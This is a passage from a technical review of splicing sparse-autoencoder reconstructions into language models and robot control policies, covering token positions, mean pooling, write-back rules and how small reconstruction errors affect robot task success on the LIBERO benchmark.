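Most of these tests score next-token predictions on existing text. When a model generates text itself, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token can alter everything after it. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the spliced model chose the same most likely token as the original 67% of the time. If each token matched independently at this rate, a ten-token continuation would match the original's completely in 0.67¹⁰ ≈ 2% of cases. Exact agreement is a strict test, though, because a different continuation can still be good.

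An evaluation tests this feedback only if the spliced model writes the text itself. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated dictionaries on 1,024 responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, but the original model had written them, so the spliced model never had to continue from its own mistakes.

*DifFRACT* (2026) comes closer. It replaces all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell with transcoders, without correcting the errors, and generates images for 512 prompts. The generator refines each image in four steps, so errors from one step enter the next. The images kept their overall composition, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. Generating a long text takes many more steps, and images may tolerate small changes better than a chain of reasoning does. A robot adds another feedback loop, because its actions change what it sees next.

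### Which positions are replaced

A splice can cover every token position or only some of them. The first position needs special care because it is the most common attention sink. Lieberum and colleagues trained their dictionaries on data without the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, so the dictionaries may reconstruct the start token badly.

They also left these tokens out of their average scores. If the dictionary still replaces the activation at the first position, leaving that position out of the average removes the loss measured there but not the damage the replacement does to later tokens. Keeping the original activation avoids both. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* discards the first two positions in its evaluation, and He and colleagues do not modify the first position when they steer Qwen3. A paper that reports the increase in loss from splicing should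 state which positions it replaced as well as which ones it scored.

Passage length also matters. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that squared error was close to zero at the start of a text and rose quickly over the first few tokens. It leveled off after about 100 tokens for attention outputs and more gradually for the residual stream. For MLP outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. The increase in the model's loss from splicing in the reconstruction was too noisy to show a clear trend, though it also seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens. Short passages may therefore make a residual-stream dictionary look better than long documents would, unless a badly reconstructed first token outweighs the effect.

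## Averaging over token positions before encoding

The splices described so far encode every token position separately. A dictionary can instead encode the average of the activations over many positions (mean pooling). Pooling is useful for finding out what a text is about, because a classifier or search engine needs only one vector per text. It is much riskier when the reconstruction goes back into the network, because every position then receives the same vector and the network loses whatever distinguished one position from another.

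### Pooling to read a text

A per-token dictionary turns a passage of 100 tokens into 100 codes, but a simple classifier needs a single input. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) summed the codes across the passage, set each entry of the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the result. With Gemma Scope dictionaries, this classifier detected jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text better than a bag-of-words classifier or one trained on the last token's activation. Some of its advantage over the last-token classifier may come from summing across tokens rather than from the dictionary, since the last-token classifier used only one position.

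Gallifant and colleagues encode each token and then pool the codes. Pooling before encoding gives a different result because the sparsity rule is not linear. Suppose a dictionary entry for threats has a weight of 8 on one token out of 100 and is inactive on the others. Summing the codes gives this entry a value of 8, well above the threshold of 1. Averaging the activations first leaves only 0.08 in that direction, and a TopK rule would probably drop it in favor of directions present throughout the passage.

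This bias toward persistent content can be an advantage. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained dictionaries on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 consecutive tokens, taken from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each chunk got about 128 active entries, as many as an ordinary dictionary in the same study used for a single token. They compared three training targets:

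- Mean-Chunk rebuilds the average activation of the chunk itself.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average activation of a neighboring chunk from the same document. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so neither contains information copied from the other.
- Joint-Chunk does both, but uses only half of the dictionary to predict the neighbor.

In a random sample of 1,000 entries from each dictionary, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk entries represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a per-token BatchTopK dictionary. After the researchers removed cue words such as "wait", Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of passages in which a writer abandons one plan for another, while the per-token dictionaries detected less than 5%. Cross-Chunk was best at search. Given one passage, it ranked another passage from the same document among the top five 77.0% of the time, even though the two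 shared few words. The best per-token dictionary did so 64.1% of the time.

All of these tests use the dictionary to read activations. Wang and colleagues also report that Mean-Chunk explains 93.8% of the variance in chunk averages, but this figure doesn't measure how well the dictionary would reconstruct any particular token's activation.

### What a copied average leaves out

A short derivation shows how far apart the two errors can be. Let h₁, …, h_S be the activations at S positions in one forward pass, and let h̄ be their average. (Earlier sections used h̄ for the average over a whole dataset.) A mean-pooled dictionary encodes h̄, decodes a single reconstruction ĥ, and copies it to all S positions. The error at position t splits into two parts:

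h_t − ĥ = (h_t − h̄) + (h̄ − ĥ)

Squaring both sides and summing over positions gives

Σ‖h_t − ĥ‖² = Σ‖h_t − h̄‖² + 2(h̄ − ĥ)·Σ(h_t − h̄) + S‖h̄ − ĥ‖²

The deviations from an average always sum to zero, so the middle term vanishes:

Σ‖h_t − ĥ‖² = Σ‖h_t − h̄‖² + S‖h̄ − ĥ‖²

Only the last term depends on the dictionary. The term before it is the variation between positions, which would remain even if the dictionary reconstructed the average perfectly.

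Here is an example with four positions and two numbers per activation:

h₁ = (2, 1), h₂ = (1, 1), h₃ = (−1, 1), h₄ = (−2, 1)

The average is (0, 1). Suppose the dictionary rebuilds it as (0, 0.9). The squared error on the average is then 0.01, or 1% of the average's squared length. The squared error over the four positions is 10 + 4 × 0.01 = 10.04, of which 10 comes from averaging and 0.04 from the dictionary's inaccuracy. If later layers used the first number to decide how far to move a robot arm forward or backward, the original activations would move it forward twice and then back twice, but after the splice it would not move.

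The same split works for the fraction of variance unexplained. Let ω be the share of the total variance that lies between positions of the same forward pass. The rest is variance between the averages of different passes. Then

FVU_token = ω + (1 − ω) · FVU_average

where FVU_average compares the reconstruction with the average and FVU_token compares it with each activation. At ω = 0.5, a dictionary that explains 98% of the variance of the averages has an FVU_token of 0.51, so it explains only 49% of the variance of the activations.

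If the reconstruction of the averaged activation replaced the activation at every position after a language model's last layer, the model would give the same next-token probabilities at every position. Replacing activations at an earlier layer would have another flaw, because the average includes tokens that come after the one being predicted. This kind of replacement makes more sense for models that produce all their outputs together, which are the source of most of the evidence.

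### Five robot policies

A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many combine a vision-language model, which processes the images and instruction, with a second network called an action expert, which produces the movements. They usually plan a short sequence of movements at once. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, plans 50 and uses one token position for each.

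Grant and colleagues spliced dictionaries into five such policies and let the policies control simulated robots. They measured rollout success, the share of complete episodes in which the robot finishes its task, on LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. They trained TopK dictionaries only on activations from successful episodes. Each dictionary had eight times as many entries as the activation has dimensions, with 64 active at once. For each layer, they compared a per-token dictionary, a mean-pooled one and a temporal-contrastive one. The last one also encodes each position separately, but an extra training term makes its codes similar from one time step to the next.

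The paper states that the pooled results use replacement write-back. The success rates below are averages over layers, with one dictionary in the policy at a time. The last two columns give the reconstruction error as a fraction, which the paper's comparison does not report for the pooled dictionaries.

| Policy | No splice | Per-token | Temporal-contrastive | Mean-pooled | Error, per-token | Error, temporal |
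|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 71.5% | 3.3% | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 46.2% | 7.3% | 0.072 | 0.342 |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 23.5% | 80.4% | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 35.1% | 66.4% | 0.002 | 0.108 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Pooling makes π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT fail almost every task. It seems to do little harm to the other three policies, and one of them, X-VLA, succeeds far more often with pooled dictionaries than with per-token ones.

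Reconstruction error does not predict these results. The per-token dictionaries for X-VLA miss less than 1% of the signal, but success falls by 45 percentage points. Those for OpenVLA-OFT miss nine times as much, and success falls by 15 points. In GR00T, the temporal-contrastive dictionaries have a slightly lower error than the per-token ones, but the model succeeds less often with them.

### Explanations for the collapse

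Grant and colleagues attribute the collapse to lost information about the phase of a movement. According to an earlier version of their paper, the first action tokens in π0.5 encode the initial direction of the arm, the middle ones the main motion, and the last ones fine adjustments. Averaging mixes these together. On this account, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T still work after averaging because their action tokens are nearly the same at every position. In the derivation's terms, ω is large in the first two policies and small in these three.

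The result for OpenVLA-OFT fits this explanation. The policy uses 56 action tokens to plan eight moves of seven numbers each, so pooling may also mix different parts of one move, such as the height of the arm and the state of the gripper.

For π0.5 there is a simpler explanation, which has nothing to do with phases. The policy generates its moves by flow matching. It starts with random noise at every action position and removes the noise over ten steps. Write ε_t for the initial noise at position t and a_t for the intended move. If the whole job took one step, the network's output at position t would have to be a_t − ε_t. Suppose a pooled splice makes the output the same at every position. The best the network can then do is to output the average, ā − ε̄, and the move at position t becomes

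ε_t + (ā − ε̄) = ā + (ε_t − ε̄)

This is the average move plus almost all of the original noise. More steps don't help, because each adds the same vector at every position and leaves the differences between positions unchanged. The layers after the splice can still use position information in their attention modules, but they cannot recover the noise, because the splice overwrote the only activations that carried it.

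Grant and colleagues found a related problem in another experiment, where they replaced activations in two late layers of π0.5's action expert with activations recorded in a different episode. When the new episode started from the same noise as the recorded one, the policy reproduced the recorded move exactly. With fresh noise, the errors in two trials had lengths of 2.18 and 3.73, compared with 1.03 for the move itself.

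This argument applies to every policy that uses flow matching, including X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T. If a pooled reconstruction replaced everything at their action positions, they should fail too, even if their action tokens differed very little apart from the noise. Their high success rates therefore need further examination.

### What pooling does to images and instructions

Grant and colleagues also tested pooling in PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0.5. On one LIBERO suite, π0.5 succeeded in 87.5% of episodes without a splice. It never succeeded with a pooled dictionary in any of PaliGemma's layers 0 to 12. Its success rate was 5% at layer 13 and 60 to 85% at the last four layers, 14 to 17. They conclude that PaliGemma's late activations hardly vary by position, as one might expect of a network that encodes the overall scene and goal.

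Another possible explanation is that the late layers tolerate pooling because their output has little effect on the action expert. In π0.5, each layer of the expert attends to the matching layer of PaliGemma, so a splice after layer 14 changes only what the expert's last three layers receive, and a splice after layer 17 changes nothing that the expert uses. Measuring ω at each layer would help to separate the two explanations.

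An experiment on instructions gives cleaner evidence about what the average loses. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, so that the policy's input no longer specified a task. They then computed, for each position, the average difference between the activations under the true instruction and under the filler. Adding this difference to the activations in one layer of the vision-language model often restored the task. Finally, they passed the edit through each kind of dictionary to test whether it still worked. The table gives the number of successful episodes.

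| Edit | X-VLA, layer 0 (of 90) | X-VLA, layer 2 (of 90) | GR00T, layer 2 (of 100) | GR00T, layer 6 (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original edit | 50 | 48 | 94 | 93 |
| Edit through per-token dictionary | 54 | 46 | 66 | 88 |
| Edit averaged over positions, no dictionary | 14 | 10 | 9 | 24 |
| Edit through pooled dictionary, position by position | 13 | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| Averaged edit through pooled dictionary | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
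| Random direction of the same length | 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The third row is the most informative because averaging the edit removes most of its effect even without a dictionary, so a better pooled dictionary could not have preserved it. X-VLA and GR00T are the two policies that seemed to do best with pooling in the main comparison, but that result does not extend to the part of the network that handles the instruction.

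π0.5 represents the goal differently. A single direction, added at all the instruction positions, restored the task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 of 150 for a random direction. An average over the instruction could therefore preserve the goal in this policy. The failures in PaliGemma's early layers may instead come from pooling the image, where each position corresponds to a different part of the picture. An average over those positions would contain little information about where the objects are.

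### Whether the other three policies really tolerate pooling

In an early version of their study, Grant and colleagues report that pooled dictionaries cause task failure even though they explain more than 95% of the variance. This would count against reconstruction error as a measure only if they compared the reconstruction with the individual activations. But they trained the pooled dictionaries to rebuild the average, and several of their figures make sense only as errors on the average. In one group of GR00T layers, for example, per-token dictionaries explained 83 to 89% of the variance and pooled ones 99%. A single vector could explain 99% of the variance of the individual activations only if they were almost identical across positions, and then a per-token dictionary should have done about as well.

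X-VLA has two very different figures. The latest version of the paper gives the pooled dictionary at layer 0 an error of 0.006, slightly lower than the per-token dictionary's 0.010. The earlier version states that pooling raises the error on LIBERO from 0.008 to 0.15. If the smaller pooled figure is the error on the average and the larger one is the error on each token, the formula above gives

ω = (0.15 − 0.006) / (1 − 0.006) ≈ 0.14

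By a rough estimate, about 14% of X-VLA's variance lies between token positions, though the two figures used may come from different layers. This is consistent with the claim that its tokens are fairly similar, but it is still a lot of variance to discard.

SmolVLA's result can be explained by where the dictionary was inserted. Its code calls the parts of each layer directly, so Grant and colleagues could not insert the dictionary into the residual stream as they did in the other policies. They inserted it at the output of the MLP instead, which leaves everything else in the residual stream intact, including the noise at each position and the differences between moves. This site matters little to SmolVLA's performance. According to the earlier version, setting a layer's MLP output to zero still left average success on the four suites at 57%, only about 10 points below the baseline. A pooled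 dictionary that keeps success at 66.4% therefore provides little evidence that SmolVLA's action tokens are alike. Changes at this site can still reduce success, though, as the temporal-contrastive dictionaries lowered it to 35.1%, further than setting the output to zero did.

The same explanation might apply to X-VLA and GR00T. The latest version of the paper states that the dictionaries for these policies replaced the full residual stream, but the earlier version states that the reconstruction tests used MLP outputs in every policy. The two versions report almost exactly the same success rates, so these descriptions cannot both be right.

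There is also a direct contradiction in the numbers. In an appendix on write-back, Grant and colleagues compare the two rules for pooled dictionaries in single test conditions:

| Policy | Replacement write-back, single condition | Residual write-back, single condition | Mean-pooled result in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0% | 73.3% | 7.3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 2.0% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
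| X-VLA | 3.3% | 100.0% | 80.4% |

For GR00T and X-VLA, the main comparison is supposed to use replacement write-back, but its results look like those for residual write-back. An unusual choice of layer could explain some of this, but for GR00T the comparison covers 16 layers. If it also covers all four suites, there are 64 conditions, and one condition at 2% would lower the average by about 1.3 points. That is the entire gap between the pooled result and the baseline, so the other conditions would have to show no damage on average. The paper's introduction also says that X-VLA and GR00T tolerate pooling only with residual write-back.

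CWRU-AISM's *Setup & Tutorial*, which the same research group wrote to accompany the code, also tells users to always choose per-token dictionaries because pooled ones cause severe task failure. The group's release page for X-VLA on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, presents the per-token dictionaries as the main release and includes the pooled ones only for transparency. This advice makes it seem unlikely that pooling raised X-VLA's success from 51% to 80%.

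### What the residual rule rescued

The appendix describes residual write-back as adding the dictionary's edit to the original activations, but it does not specify the edit. If there was none, the activations were unchanged and the "rescue" was guaranteed. The OpenVLA-OFT result suggests there was an edit, since 73.3% is well below the policy's usual 95.4%.

Another remark in the appendix suggests what happened. Grant and colleagues write that the choice of write-back makes no difference to per-token dictionaries. This is wrong for residual write-back in the usual sense, which keeps the reconstruction error. The remark would be correct if the "edit" were the change that the dictionary makes to the average, so that position t receives

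h_t + (ĥ − h̄)

With a per-token dictionary, the average covers one position and equals h_t, so the result is ĥ, as under replacement. With a pooled dictionary, the error at every position is h̄ − ĥ, so the rule removes the first term of the decomposition, Σ‖h_t − h̄‖², and leaves only the dictionary's error on the average.

If this reading is correct, the rescue shows that the policies fail because they lose the variation between positions, and that they still work despite the dictionary's error in the average. The reading would also explain why pooling appears to beat per-token encoding in X-VLA, if the main comparison used this rule by mistake. The pooled dictionary would then disturb only the average, while the per-token dictionary would disturb each position differently. But this is an inference from one remark, and the appendix gives no residual result for π0.5.

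There is good evidence that π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT collapse. The claim that some policies work better with pooling is not well supported, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers inserted the dictionaries and conflicting results for the same write-back rule. Repeating the X-VLA and GR00T tests with both rules at the same layers would settle whether the claim is true.

### Sharing information over time without averaging

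Averaging is a crude way to make a dictionary pick up content that lasts for more than one token. The temporal-contrastive dictionaries were an attempt to get the same benefit while still encoding each position separately. Their extra training term compares the code z_i at one time step with the codes z′_j at the next:

contrastive loss = −log [ exp(s(z_i, z′_i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(z_i, z′_j)) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity, z′_i is the code for the same token position one step later, and the sum runs over all 512 examples in the batch. The loss is low when a code resembles its successor more than it resembles the others. A code identical to its successor and perpendicular to the other 511 would have a loss of log(1 + 511/e) ≈ 5.24. The trained dictionaries for π0.5 and X-VLA reached 5.26.

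In the layer that Grant and colleagues examined, training made successive codes almost the same, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.857 to 0.997. Successive codes already shared most of their active entries, so training only had to make the weights more alike. Grant and colleagues argue that this erases the phase of the movement. At a similarity of 0.997, the code can still turn by about 4 degrees per step, compared with 31 degrees before, so slow changes over a long episode could survive. Small changes from one step to the next are more likely to disappear, and they account for so little variance that losing them barely changes the reconstruction error.

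Success fell in all five policies, but the cause is clearer in some than in others. In SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, the reconstruction error also rose sharply, which could by itself explain the drop. The results for π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T are better evidence that phases play a role, since the error stayed below 3% in those policies. Grant and colleagues tried only one weight for the contrastive term, and a smaller weight might do less harm.

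Pooling removes the differences between positions within a single forward pass, but it does not make successive time steps more alike. The mean-pooled codes had a similarity of 0.852 from one time step to the next, about the same as the per-token codes.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each dictionary entry learn for itself how long to carry information forward. If a_j(t) is the ordinary activation of entry j at token t, the decoder uses

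m_j(t) = λ_j · m_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) · a_j(t)

Each dictionary entry uses a running average with its own memory parameter λ_j, between 0 and 1. At λ_j = 0, the entry behaves like one in an ordinary dictionary. At λ_j = 0.9, half of an activation's influence remains after about 7 tokens, and at 0.99, after about 69. The decoder must still reconstruct the activation at every token, so the training loss penalizes an entry for blurring differences between positions. The average includes only the current and earlier tokens, so information from later tokens can't leak in.

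On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, these dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. Because old activations fade slowly, the decoder can use more non-zero entries than an ordinary dictionary's, but reconstruction quality remained comparable when Luo and colleagues limited it to the same 20 entries per token. Training gave most entries a short memory and a small minority a long one. A simple classifier using only the slowest-fading entries predicted a text's subject almost as well as one using entries the researchers had selected with subject labels. These dictionaries therefore provide some of the benefits for interpretation that chunk-level dictionaries do, while still reconstructing individual tokens.

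## Small errors in robot control

Encoding each position separately avoids the collapse that pooling causes, but it doesn't always preserve a robot policy's behavior. Dictionaries that explain more than 99% of the variance reduce rollout success to zero in one policy, while less accurate ones do no measurable harm in another. This difference seems to depend largely on how the policy turns its activations into movements.

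### Why errors build up over an episode

A robot policy partly determines its own input, unlike a language model scored on existing text. If the arm stops two centimeters short of a bowl, the policy has to act on a camera image that shows the arm in the wrong place. Even unmodified policies can fail this way. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that close the gripper on empty air, move it to the destination and open it there as if they had delivered the object.

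The scoring is also harsher. Loss is an average, so if splicing raised it by 1 nat on 1% of tokens, the average would rise by only 0.01. An episode succeeds or fails as a whole. Suppose that splicing adds a probability p of a fatal mistake at each step, and that the steps are independent. The chance of getting through n steps without such a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 200 steps:

| Added chance of a fatal mistake per step | Episodes without one |
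|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 37% |
| 1% | 13% |

In practice, each step affects later ones. A small mistake can put the robot in an unfamiliar position where further mistakes are more likely, but a policy can also recover, for example by trying again after it misses a bowl. Grant and colleagues ablated dictionary entries in GR00T during only part of an episode, while keeping the reconstruction error. Ablating them early lowered success by 29.7 percentage points, almost as much as ablating them throughout (30.5 points). Ablating them in the middle or late part lowered success by about 14 points. Early mistakes have more time to grow, but the start of a movement may also depend more on the ablated entries.

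### Actions written as tokens

OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, uses the language model Llama 2 to control a robot arm. Each action is seven numbers that describe the arm's movement and the gripper. OpenVLA divides each number's range into 256 bins, assigns a token to each bin, and generates the seven tokens one after another. For each number, it picks the token with the highest logit, an operation called argmax.

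Grant and colleagues trained dictionaries for OpenVLA that explained 87 to 96% of the variance. When they spliced one in, the policy failed every episode unless the splice was at the last layer. They attribute this to the argmax, which can turn a small error into a different action. Suppose the bin for moving forward at half speed has a logit of 5.0 and the bin for standing still has 4.9. An error that lowers the first logit by 0.2 stops the arm. A changed token can also alter the tokens after it. Even if each of an action's seven tokens independently had a 95% chance of staying the same, all seven would stay the same in only 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of actions.

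However, bins can also protect a policy from small errors. If the best bin scores far above the others, a small error doesn't change the argmax. If an error does shift the choice to a neighboring bin, the movement changes by only 1/256 of its range. Success can fall to zero only if the errors often push the policy into distant bins.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) observed such jumps. They spliced per-token dictionaries with about 64 active entries into OpenVLA and π0.5, one layer at a time, using replacement write-back without edits. Each spliced result in the table covers 400 episodes across the four LIBERO suites.

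| Policy | Layer | Explained variance | Success, no splice | Success, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, action expert | 0 | 99.7% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| π0.5, action expert | 5 | 99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert | 11 | 98.4% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
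| π0.5, action expert | 17 (last) | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

In the failed OpenVLA episodes, the policy typically started outputting near-zero actions and never recovered. When the arm stands still, the next image is almost the same as the last one, so the policy outputs a near-zero action again. This strongly violates the independence assumption, since one wrong action can decide the rest of the episode. π0.5 starts each plan from fresh random noise, which may help it avoid getting stuck.

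The errors in OpenVLA may also be larger than the explained variance suggests. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries trained on its layer 20 without two tokens per frame whose activations have far larger norms than the rest. With about 50 active entries, one of these dictionaries left 19.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.1 to 0.2% for Jin and colleagues' dictionaries at layers 16 and 24. The comparison is loose because the training methods differ, but Llama 2 is known for massive activations, which can inflate explained variance. The reconstruction errors that make OpenVLA fail may therefore not be small.

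### The same backbone with continuous actions

OpenVLA-OFT uses the same backbone but outputs the seven numbers directly instead of choosing bins. Small errors in its activations can therefore cause small errors in its movements. In the pooling comparison, per-token dictionaries lowered the policy's average success rate only from 95.4% to 80.1%.

Grant and colleagues also state that continuous actions enable SAE intervention at 99.2% success, which is hard to reconcile with their own average of 80.1%. Even on the best suite, the average over layers was only 86.6%. Nor can the 99.2% be the result for one layer on one suite of this sweep, because each such result covers 25 episodes and so can't fall between 96% and 100%. It equals OFT's success without a splice on LIBERO's object suite, so it may be a baseline reported in the wrong place. The 80.1% is the better estimate of what to expect from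 a typical layer.

An improvement from 0% to 80% is still large, but the two policies differ in more than their use of bins. OFT produces eight actions in a single pass, so an error in one number does not enter the input for the next, and the policy makes fewer separate decisions per episode. Grant and colleagues did not test these changes separately.

In layers 1 to 15, the average activations of OpenVLA and OFT had a cosine similarity above 0.999, and the networks differed most at the last layer. This suggests that the difference in tolerance comes from the late layers and the output method, although a few very large values shared by both networks could produce a high similarity by themselves. OpenVLA tolerates a splice only at the end, whereas OFT's success declines when the splice comes after layer 20, so distance from the output can't explain the results for both policies.

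### Longer tasks and sparser codes

The table shows how many percentage points each policy's success rate falls with per-token dictionaries, based on Grant and colleagues' averages over layers. The long suite, LIBERO-10, contains tasks with several stages.

| LIBERO suite | π0.5, no splice | π0.5, spliced | Loss | OFT, no splice | OFT, spliced | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 92.8% | 90.0% | 2.8 | 92.4% | 78.2% | 14.2 |
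| Object | 87.6% | 81.9% | 5.7 | 99.2% | 86.6% | 12.6 |
| Goal | 93.2% | 83.1% | 10.1 | 98.8% | 81.0% | 17.8 |
| Long | 86.0% | 70.3% | 15.7 | 91.2% | 74.5% | 16.7 |

π0.5 loses the most on long tasks, as one would expect if errors accumulate. A rough calculation shows how far length alone can explain the pattern. On the goal suite, splicing leaves 83.1/93.2, or 89%, of π0.5's original success. In a separate experiment with GR00T, episodes averaged 108 steps on the goal suite and 303 on the long one, 2.8 times as many. If the risk per step were constant and π0.5's episodes had similar relative lengths, splicing would leave 0.89^2.8, or about 73%, of its original success on the long suite. The observed figure is 82%, so the risk per step seems to be lower there.

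Length doesn't explain the gap between the goal and spatial suites either. When Jin and colleagues approximated the path of π0.5's arm with straight segments, the two suites needed about the same number of points, 3.9 and 4.1 per episode, but π0.5 loses more than three times as much success on the goal suite. OFT doesn't even lose the most success on the long suite. The kind of task also matters, perhaps because some tasks require more precise movements.

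The number of active entries has a stronger effect. Grant and colleagues repeated the π0.5 test at layers 5 and 11 of the action expert with k = 32 and k = 128. Combining the two layers gives 60 spliced episodes per suite at each k:

| LIBERO suite | No splice | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 80.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Object | 86.7% | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| Goal | 93.3% | 56.7% | 95.0% |
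| Long | 90.0% (k = 32 run), 83.3% (k = 128 run) | 31.7% | 73.3% |

Across all suites, success rises from 45% at k = 32 to 85% at k = 128, about the same as the policy without a splice. The unspliced rates come from only 30 episodes each, so the apparent improvement on the spatial suite is probably due to chance. On the long suite, success at k = 128 is still 10 points below the unspliced policy, but this could also be due to chance.

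At k = 64, success rates on the goal suite were 80% at layer 5 and 87% at layer 11, between those for k = 32 and k = 128 at both layers. Cutting the training data to a quarter lowered success less than halving k did. Across three amounts of data, success on this suite stayed between 78 and 92%, compared with 96% without a splice. A researcher who chooses a very sparse dictionary because its codes are easier to read may therefore be studying a policy that no longer works when the dictionary is in place.

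Dictionaries with similar sparsity and reconstruction error can have different effects on a robot's success rate. At k = 64, Grant and colleagues' dictionaries for π0.5's action expert had an average error of 1.8% and lowered the success rate by 8.6 percentage points. Jin and colleagues' dictionaries had a similar average error, 1.6%, and a similar number of active entries, but the success rate hardly changed. The studies differ in the sparsity rule, the dictionary size, the layers tested and the policy's own success rate, and nobody has tested which of these differences is responsible.

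### Editing a policy while it acts

Jin and colleagues used the splicing test to choose layers for their main experiment, in which they looked for dictionary entries that matter at particular moments, such as a grasp. They identified candidate moments from the shape of the arm's path, grouped similar ones into events, and ranked the entries by how sharply their activation changed around those events. They then zeroed one entry at a time and ran complete episodes.

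These ablations used residual write-back, which mattered for OpenVLA because replacement write-back roughly halves its success even at the last layer. Zeroing one of the top five event-related entries at that layer lowered average success from 68.0% to 48.8%, while zeroing randomly chosen entries gave 68.7%.

A policy that tolerates splicing can still be very sensitive to edits. In π0.5's action expert, replacing the whole activation with its reconstruction did not reduce success, but zeroing a single top-ranked entry usually reduced it to almost zero. This may be partly because removing a strongly active entry can change the activation much more than the reconstruction error does.

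The direction of an error also matters. In a separate test at layer 17, Jin and colleagues reduced a selected dictionary entry to 60% of its value and compared the effect with that of equally large changes in other directions. Success fell from 99% to 77% for the dictionary entry, to 79.5% for a principal component of the activations and to 89% for a random direction. This resembles the pattern in GPT-2, where errors along directions in which real activations vary do more harm than random errors. In OpenVLA, none of these changes had a clear effect.

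Longer edits also reduced success more. On episodes that the unmodified π0.5 completed, zeroing an entry for the last 10 steps before the expected finish gave a success rate of 84%, compared with 71% for the last 30 steps and 17% for the whole episode.

### Dictionaries that only read the agent

Other work on agents never puts an unedited reconstruction back into the policy, so it doesn't show how much doing so would harm control. Ahmed and colleagues use a dictionary to monitor a running policy and raise an alarm when the dictionary's features begin to resemble those of failed episodes. On π0.5 in simulation, this monitor separated failures from successes about as well as one that used the full activations, and it had 3% false alarms compared with the other's 6%. The π0.5 dictionaries at layer 11 left about a quarter of the variance unexplained on new object layouts. A reconstruction that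 poor might ruin the policy if it replaced the activation, but the dictionary can still be used for monitoring if its code retains signs of failure.

Ahmed and colleagues also ran complete episodes with one entry fixed at a high value. In OpenVLA, this usually moved the arm in the direction the entry's label predicted, but in π0.5 it moved the arm the opposite way. Fixing the π0.5 entry labeled as movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. An entry can therefore reliably indicate an action without pushing the policy toward it.

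Lee and colleagues use a dictionary to retrain the policy. They find entries that are active when a robot acts as if it had grasped an object that it missed, then fine-tune the policy's weights to suppress those entries and strengthen ones associated with success. This training uses only the encoder, and the finished policy runs without a dictionary. Success rose by an average of 22.1 points, but this measures how useful the features are for training, not how accurate the reconstruction is.

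Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small transformer that plays a game by reinforcement learning. It has to sort shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, and learns only whether each move was accepted. They trained the SAE with an extra term for predicting the agent's actions:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

Here ℓ is the vector of the agent's action logits, G is a linear map trained along with the SAE, and α is 0.1. The extra term encourages the SAE to keep enough information in the code to predict the action. It does not require the agent to choose the same action from ĥ, because G takes the code as input and bypasses the agent's output layers.

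The resulting entries that were at least 80% precise for a bucket covered every decision involving it, compared with 79% of decisions for shapes. Some of this success is expected because the bucket is part of the action that the extra term trains the code to predict. Tan and colleagues analyzed saved activations after the games and never ran the agent with the dictionary inserted. The game might also be more forgiving than a robot task, because a rejected move leaves the board unchanged and gives the agent new information for its next attempt.

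### Results on physical robots

No published work appears to have measured unedited splicing on a physical robot. Jin and colleagues scaled individual entries of π0.5 on a Mobile ALOHA arm that had to approach red or yellow chips. At layer 17, stronger suppression left the arm farther from the chips of the requested color. The researchers limited the range of edits because aggressive ones could cause large and dangerous movements.

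Lee and colleagues tested their retrained policies on a Franka arm, and Ahmed and colleagues tested their monitor on the same kind of arm. The monitor's detection was much less reliable on the arm than in simulation, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds. The uncertainty ranges for the main version of the monitor included chance performance on both tasks.

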